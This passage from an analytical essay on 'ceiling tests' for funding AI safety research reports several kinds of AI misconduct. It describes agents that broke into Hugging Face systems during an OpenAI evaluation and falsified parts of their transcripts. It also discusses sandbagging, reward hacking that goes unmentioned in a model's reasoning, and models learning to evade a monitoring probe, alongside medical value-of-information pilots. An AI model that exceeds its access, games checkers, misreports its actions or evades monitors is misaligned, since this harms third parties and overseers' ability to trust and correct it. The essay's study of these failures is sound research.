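A perfect detector could have given about three days' warning counting only from July 8, or more than six weeks counting from the first signs in May. But staff already had some warning, and on June 27 they looked into the activity and let the evaluation continue. They acted on July 5, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

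A detector's benefit therefore depends on what people do with its alerts. Suppose a monitor flags 40% of serious incidents in time and staff stop half of those, preventing 20% overall. A perfect monitor with the same staff would prevent 50%, and the original monitor with staff who stopped every flagged incident would prevent 40%. Preventing every incident would require improving both. A ceiling test that counted each flag as a success would give the perfect monitor a score of 100%, twice the share of incidents it would prevent with the same staff.

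OpenAI used to monitor its models' reasoning mainly in internal coding, and now aims to monitor it in every setting where a model can use tools. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and gives no false-alarm rate. METR's investigation did not cover the claim. A better check would be to run the monitor, unchanged, on all the records from those weeks, including the harmless ones, and count the other pages it would have sent. None of these developer accounts includes a ceiling analysis of a deployed monitor, though this claim comes closest.

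Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing part of the incident, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR acknowledges in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

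Neither company's records were enough to explain the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events but initially couldn't identify the model responsible. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so the recorded command wasn't the one that ran. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs or runs, but investigators still need to compare a transcript with independent system records before using it as ground truth.

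### Whether intent to deceive has a ground truth

OpenAI and METR also describe the agents' motive differently. OpenAI says they were trying to find solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Both agree that the agents broke into another company's systems, so that label is secure, but any label for their motive is still open to argument.

Testing a deception detector requires cases labelled as deceptive or not, and those labels are disputed. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. To label a case, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

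A misleading answer may be just a reflex. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Researchers can investigate by changing the situation and checking whether the model adapts to what the other party believes, but each case takes careful work.

The model may also be treating the scenario as fiction and playing a part, which would make its lie a doubtful example of deception. In one test that Smith and colleagues examined, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security incident from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a false assurance, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When the researchers asked models whether such prompts seemed like ones they would meet in real use, the larger and newer models mostly found them unconvincing.

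Prompts can also change what a model appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. Scoring the claim as a lie could therefore penalise an honest mistake.

The objection about playing a part applies to MALT's prompted sandbagging. Claude was told to do badly, and the edited reasoning makes it look as if the model had chosen to. A monitor's score on these transcripts measures how well it recognises text about sabotage. That score may not carry over to a model that sabotages work for its own reasons.

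Smith and colleagues consider several replies to their argument. One is that researchers could instead detect statements the model believes are false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, and a detector could help researchers question a suspect model. But researchers would still have to establish what the model believes, and it is unclear how they should label fiction.

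Researchers can also label a transcript honest or deceptive based on the model's chain of thought. Smith and colleagues accept this for current models, which generally need to write out a complicated plan to carry it out. But any deception the model doesn't write down will be labelled honest. A perfect detector would then lose points for catching it, while a detector that only recognised words about deceiving people could get a perfect score. The measured ceiling would therefore be too low in cases of unwritten deception, which worry safety researchers most.

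Researchers can also train a false belief into a model, but they must still check that the model really holds it. Another option is to study agents whose actions may contradict what they say. Actions are better evidence than words alone, but real behaviour usually has several possible explanations. A detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't deny this, but without clear examples of strategic deception nobody could show that it did, and a developer would need good evidence before halting a deployment because of an alarm.

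For most ceiling tests, it seems best to label behaviour rather than intent. A checker can establish that a model tampered with a test without determining why, and Smith and colleagues agree that specifying what a detector should catch in current models may be more tractable. In EleutherAI's later data, the model's reasoning did not mention exploiting or cheating in 35 of 56 successful exploits at one early point in training. Labels based on intent would have left out most of these exploits, although each one got a wrong answer past the checker.

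Sandbagging is harder to handle this way, because a model that deliberately does badly may produce the same transcript as one that can't do better. METR suggests comparing a model's performance across tasks and evaluations, which might reveal an unexplained drop. Such a drop would give investigators a reason to look closer, but they couldn't use it to label any single transcript.

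## How ceiling results enter decisions about research funding

Unlike the imaginary funder in the theory examples, who always followed the calculations, real committees have other criteria, doubts about the numbers and their own opinions. The best evidence of how they respond comes from medicine, where researchers have several times shown committees an estimate of what a piece of research could be worth.

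### British pilots

Health economists apply the value-of-information calculation to choices between treatments. They estimate how much better off the average patient would be if doctors knew for certain which treatment was best, convert that gain into money, and multiply it by the number of patients. The result is a kind of ceiling on spending, because a trial that costs more isn't worth running.

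In *A pilot study on the use of decision theory*, Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues (2004) tried decision theory with the programme that commissions research for Britain's National Health Service (NHS). They analysed screening for macular degeneration (an eye disease), manual therapy for asthma and for chronic lung disease, and antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections. Each topic took about six weeks of a researcher's working time, and the panels that rank research proposals received a short report on each.

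In a later pilot for NICE, which advises the NHS in England and Wales on treatments, Claxton, Eggington and colleagues estimated the value of perfect information for six topics (*A Pilot Study of Value of Information Analysis to Support Research Recommendations*, 2005).

| Topic | Value of perfect information | Conclusion about further research |
|---|---|---|
| Clopidogrel and dipyridamole to prevent strokes and heart attacks | £865m for stroke patients, £240m to £710m for other groups | A priority, especially for stroke and heart attack patients |
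| Glycoprotein IIb/IIIa drugs for acute heart disease | £171m | A priority, with deaths as the main outcome |
| Drugs for multiple sclerosis | £86.2m | Worthwhile, partly on costs and quality of life |
| Antiviral drugs for influenza | £66.7m | Study quality of life with influenza |
| Screening for macular degeneration | £6.2m or £15.3m, depending on the patient's eyesight | Study quality of life with and without treatment |
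| Liquid-based cytology for cervical screening | £2.8m or £20m, depending on the scenario | Not a priority |

The calculation can also show which part of a problem most needs study, as Ng's table does for the parts of a face-recognition system. For influenza, better evidence on patients' quality of life was worth £44.3 million, while better evidence on how well either of two drugs relieved symptoms was worth less than £0.5 million. Further trials of a third drug had no value.

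However, the figures depend heavily on assumptions. In the macular degeneration study, different assumptions about how home screening would affect visits to a specialist moved the value for patients with better eyesight from £6.3 million to £30.5 million. A £10 million study would not be worth its cost at the lower figure but might be at the higher one.

Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018) later reported in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* that the committees found the British results interesting but didn't change their decisions. Some members were unfamiliar with the methods, and some questioned the models. In *Value of information analysis*, a set of slides looking back on the pilots, Claxton describes the method as a solution for people "who didn't think they had a problem". He also notes that NICE could only recommend research,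 and that its recommendations had little effect on what others commissioned.

British funders later used the method for some difficult decisions. In one of Claxton's examples, an analysis of group B streptococcal infection in newborns informed the decision to commission a large trial. But Claxton and Sculpher (2006), in *Using Value of Information Analysis to Prioritise Health Research*, contrasted the increasingly formal analysis behind decisions to adopt treatments with the way funders chose research. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information: A Tool to Improve Research Prioritization and Reduce Waste*, found that experts still mostly set research priorities by subjective consensus.

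### American cancer trials

American committees changed their rankings more readily. In *Value of Research Analyses in Research Prioritization of Cancer Genomic Applications*, a group of stakeholders ranked three genetic or tumour-marker tests as candidates for research. Their first choice, a test for early lung cancer, had an estimated research value of $2.2 to $2.8 billion. The estimate was only $33 million for their second choice, a test for advanced lung cancer, and $2.1 billion for their third, a test for recurrent breast cancer. After seeing these figures, they swapped second and third place.

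Carlson and his colleagues worked with SWOG, a large cancer-trials network. Its executive committee decides which proposals to send to the National Cancer Institute for possible funding. Members scored nine proposed trials from 1 (best) to 5, then saw estimates of each trial's value and scored the trials again.

| Proposed trial | Estimated value | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer of unknown origin | $16.4bn | 4.00 | 4.00 |
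| Bladder | $2.4bn | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| Breast (276 patients) | $2.4bn | 2.75 | 2.88 |
| Pancreatic | $0.73bn | 2.50 | 2.83 |
| Breast (60 patients) | −$0.03bn | 2.88 | 3.38 |
| Breast (1,000 patients) | −$0.07bn | 2.50 | 2.56 |
| Gastric | −$1.1bn | 2.50 | 3.40 |
| Colorectal (86 patients) | −$1.1bn | 2.22 | 2.50 |
| Colorectal (102 patients) | −$2.1bn | 3.00 | 4.00 |

Eight scores changed, seven of them for the worse, but no proposal moved from approval to rejection or vice versa. The ranking did change. The gastric trial fell from joint second to seventh, so a committee with money for only three or four trials might have picked a different set. The most valuable trial by far still tied for the worst score, while a trial with an estimated value of minus $1.1 billion ended up tied for first. Carlson and colleagues found no significant link between a trial's estimated value and how much its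 score changed.

The negative figures arose mainly because many of the drugs were very expensive. Free information can't hurt a decision maker who is able to ignore it. But if a trial succeeds and doctors then prescribe a drug that costs more than its benefits are worth by the economists' standard, the trial has made things worse by that standard. Investigators complained that drug prices were outside their control, so the researchers added an estimate based on health benefits alone.

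At the end, 42% of the committee members who answered a survey supported adding such estimates to the review process, 41% were neutral and 17% were opposed. Some disagreement was expected, since members had other criteria and weren't bound by the figures. But a funder who wants a ceiling result to affect a decision should probably agree with the committee beforehand on what result would count against a proposal.

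### DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team decided to put less work into sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Researchers hoped each feature would match a concept people could understand, such as danger or profanity. The team had invested heavily in SAEs and wanted to know whether they were useful for a practical task.

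Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose to study the detection of harmful intent in messages to Gemma 2, a chatbot with nine billion parameters. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some of which used jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests). They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. They expected probes that used only a few SAE features to perform better on the new prompts, because such probes would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

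Instead, an ordinary linear probe, which reads the raw activations, generalized better than the SAE probes. Its AUC was 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new prompts. Probes that read a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data, and those that read about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

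Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. A linear probe trained on activations that an SAE had compressed and rebuilt scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than a probe trained on the raw activations. The gap was 0.039 when the SAE had been trained on chat data.

The team didn't think this result alone was sufficient reason to change direction. It also considered other groups' disappointing results with SAEs in probing, unlearning and steering models. In one of these studies, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match several apparent advantages of SAEs. A related post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes how promising gains kept disappearing when the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

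There are reasonable objections to judging SAEs on the harmful-intent task. The team had used SAEs to clean the data, which also helped the linear probe. For example, an SAE feature for question marks led the researchers to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. SAEs may also do better on other tasks, and another group had found that they had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse. Smith and colleagues acknowledge these points and still consider SAEs useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, but no longer expect them to transform the field. They planned to move on to other subjects, including deliberately deceptive test models and ways to compare models.

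### What a ceiling would have added

The DeepMind team had a linear probe as a baseline but had no ceiling. A ceiling test would have replaced the sparse autoencoder with a perfect one, whose features matched the concepts Gemma really uses. Nobody could run that test because nobody knows what those concepts are, and the team isn't sure they exist.

Losing to a strong baseline is a good reason not to use today's SAEs for this task, but it doesn't show whether better SAEs would win. No SAE could have won by more than 0.001 here, because the linear probe was already that close to the maximum score. The team says it is now unsure whether even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. Better training might help a great deal if the SAEs learned the relevant concepts badly, but even perfect features wouldn't help if harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts.

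The team's decision still looks reasonable. It was choosing how to spend its own time, and several groups had tried with little success to find a task on which SAEs beat simpler methods. The team didn't need a ceiling result to conclude that other projects looked more promising. A funder who wanted to rule out all future SAEs would need stronger evidence.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. This suggests that SAEs have a lot of room to improve, at least on such data, but it doesn't show whether improving them would be useful. Researchers could test that by giving a probe all the true features and checking whether it beats a linear probe on a difficult task with the same data.

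### A decision table for funders

DeepMind was allocating its own researchers' time, not using a ceiling test to choose between proposals as an outside funder would. The medical committees saw estimates from models rather than results from oracle runs. Rules for AI safety funders therefore have to be based on arithmetic and experiments, without a funder's track record to support them.

In the table, a ceiling is low if the whole headroom is worth less than the project costs. Recovery is high if the share of headroom recovered, multiplied by the value of the whole headroom, is more than the project costs.

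| Result | Usual choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low ceiling | Decline | Even full recovery wouldn't cover the cost |
| High ceiling, low recovery | Fund a small study of the shortfall | Much remains to be gained, but the present method doesn't gain enough to pay for itself |
| High ceiling, high recovery | Fund a trial close to real use | The method pays for itself in tests, though it may do worse in practice |
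| Ceiling exceeded | Find the cause before deciding | The oracle wasn't an upper bound, or the score is wrong |
| Ceiling unmeasurable | Use other evidence, or fund work on ground truth | A missing number is not evidence that the idea is bad |

Before declining a project with a low ceiling, a funder should check that the oracle was good. For example, the ground-truth labels that Wong and colleagues used worked well for penalties in the first round but proved too narrow for screening. Trying another use of the flags takes little effort compared with what would be lost by abandoning a good idea.

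When the ceiling is high and a method recovers little of it, a small grant should pay only for finding out why the method falls short. The large remaining gain can tempt funders to keep paying, however hard the problem is.

High recovery can weaken the case for more research on a method. If the method has gained 18 of 20 available points, another project can add at most two, and getting people to use the method may be worth more. Claxton makes the same distinction in medicine between the value of new evidence and the value of acting on evidence doctors already have.

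When a method scores above its ceiling, the improvement may be real, as with the well-chosen chess puzzles, or it may come from gaming the score or from noise. If the improvement holds up, the funder should use the new score as the reference point and recalculate the headroom.

When a ceiling can't be measured, experts can at least estimate a range. The SWOG researchers found that specialists struggled to say how uncertain they were about a treatment, so they surveyed a whole disease committee instead of only the people proposing the trial, and included figures on how past trials had turned out. An AI safety funder could similarly keep a record of how much headroom its past projects recovered.

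Funders that publish calls for proposals, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, could ask applicants for the information needed to fill in the table: the scores of the best simple method and the oracle, the number of runs behind each score, and the source of the ground truth. Applicants who can't supply an oracle score could explain why and say what it would cost to get one.

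### Applying the table to a probe-based monitor

Suppose a team asks for $400,000 to build a probe that a lab would use to monitor its next 20 training runs of coding models. The funder values preventing reward hacking in one run at $100,000, about what the lab would spend to repair the model. All the figures in this example, including the test results, are invented.

The funder first pays for some small test runs. Reward hacking takes over in eight of ten runs without a monitor and in none of ten runs with an oracle penalty. At those rates, an oracle would save 16 of the lab's 20 runs, so the headroom is worth $1.6 million. Building the probe would cost a quarter of that, so it would need to recover a quarter of the headroom to break even, before other costs.

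The team next tests a simulated monitor with the error rates it expects, catching 80% of hacks and wrongly flagging 10% of honest attempts. At those rates, and with the rewards that Wong and colleagues used, honest work would earn a higher average reward than hacking if the model solved more than 30% of the problems. Three of ten runs end in hacking. The team then tries a prototype of the real probe. The model can learn the prototype's weak spots, and five of ten runs end in hacking.

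The probe also has continuing costs. Using it and remeasuring its catch rate after training costs $3,000 per run. False alarms make the model learn less from its honest attempts, so the lab spends $5,000 per run on extra training. Over 20 runs, the two costs come to $60,000 and $100,000.

| Monitor | Test runs that hack | Lab runs saved | Value of runs saved | Running cost | Cost of false alarms | Net value after building cost |
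|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 of 10 | 16 | $1,600,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $1,140,000 |
| Simulated | 3 of 10 | 10 | $1,000,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $440,000 |
| Prototype probe | 5 of 10 | 6 | $600,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Prototype, if one more run had hacked | 6 of 10 | 4 | $400,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | −$160,000 |

Evasion and other patterned errors have removed most of the profit predicted in the simulation. With continuing costs included, the probe has to recover 35% of the headroom to break even, so at most 52% of runs can end in hacking. Five of the prototype's ten runs ended in hacking, which is within that limit, but ten runs are far too few to rely on, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

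More runs would be worth the money. Anwar and colleagues estimated a cost of $100 per run for their small models, so 90 more would cost $9,000. If half of all 100 runs ended in hacking, the plausible range for the true rate would narrow to about 40% to 60%. The funder might still be unsure whether the true rate was above or below 52%, but the possible loss from a wrong choice would be much smaller.

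The funder should also compare the probe with a cheaper alternative, as the DeepMind team did with SAEs. Suppose an ordinary LLM judge that costs little to set up reduces hacking to six runs in ten. The probe would then save only two more of the lab's 20 runs than the judge would. Those two runs are worth $200,000, half the cost of building the probe, before counting any difference in operating costs.

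Based on these figures, the funder should turn down the $400,000 request for now and offer a small grant for more prototype runs and a proper comparison with the judge. The oracle result alone would have made the full grant seem clearly justified.

### The case against using ceiling tests across a portfolio

A funder who ranks every proposal by its measured headroom will tend to favour problems with checkable answers. Tests can show whether code works, but researchers still disagree about which transcripts show strategic deception. A deception project may therefore have no headroom figure, even if it matters more. Medicine has a similar difficulty, since the method Carlson and colleagues used couldn't easily handle trials without a comparison group. Investigators also complained that population totals put trials for uncommon cancers at a disadvantage, and Carlson and colleagues responded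 by adding estimates per patient.

A funder without a measurement will still act on a guess about how much an idea could achieve. Claxton says much the same about funders who can't afford a formal analysis. This is a good reason to write the guess down, but a committee may still find a measured $1.6 million easier to approve than an estimate of the same size. Setting aside part of the budget in advance for problems without ground truth would be a more dependable remedy. Some of that money could pay for shared test cases, which would make later proposals easier to judge.

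Results on current models may also not hold for later ones. A weak-to-strong method that closed most of the gap on small models made no clear difference in Anthropic's production training. A more capable model can also move the ceiling in either direction. It might find hacks that the oracle's labels don't cover, or solve so many problems honestly that it has little reason to hack.

Funders can partly deal with this by repeating the oracle run on models of several sizes. If the headroom shrinks steadily as models grow, a two-year project is a worse investment than the latest result suggests. Funders can also set an expiry date for each result. The SWOG analysis assumed that what doctors learned from a trial would stay relevant for ten years, which would be far too long for most measurements on AI models. Neither precaution helps much if a future model behaves in a way that no current model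 does, so some grants will have to rest on arguments about such models.

Adding up ceilings across projects can count the same benefit twice. If a probe and an LLM judge could each save the same 16 training runs, funding both could still save only those 16. In the NICE pilot, Claxton and colleagues similarly warned that adding the values for separate patient groups would overstate the total, because evidence about one group can also inform treatment of another. A funder considering several monitors for the same problem should test them together where possible, and count only what each adds to those it already plans to support.
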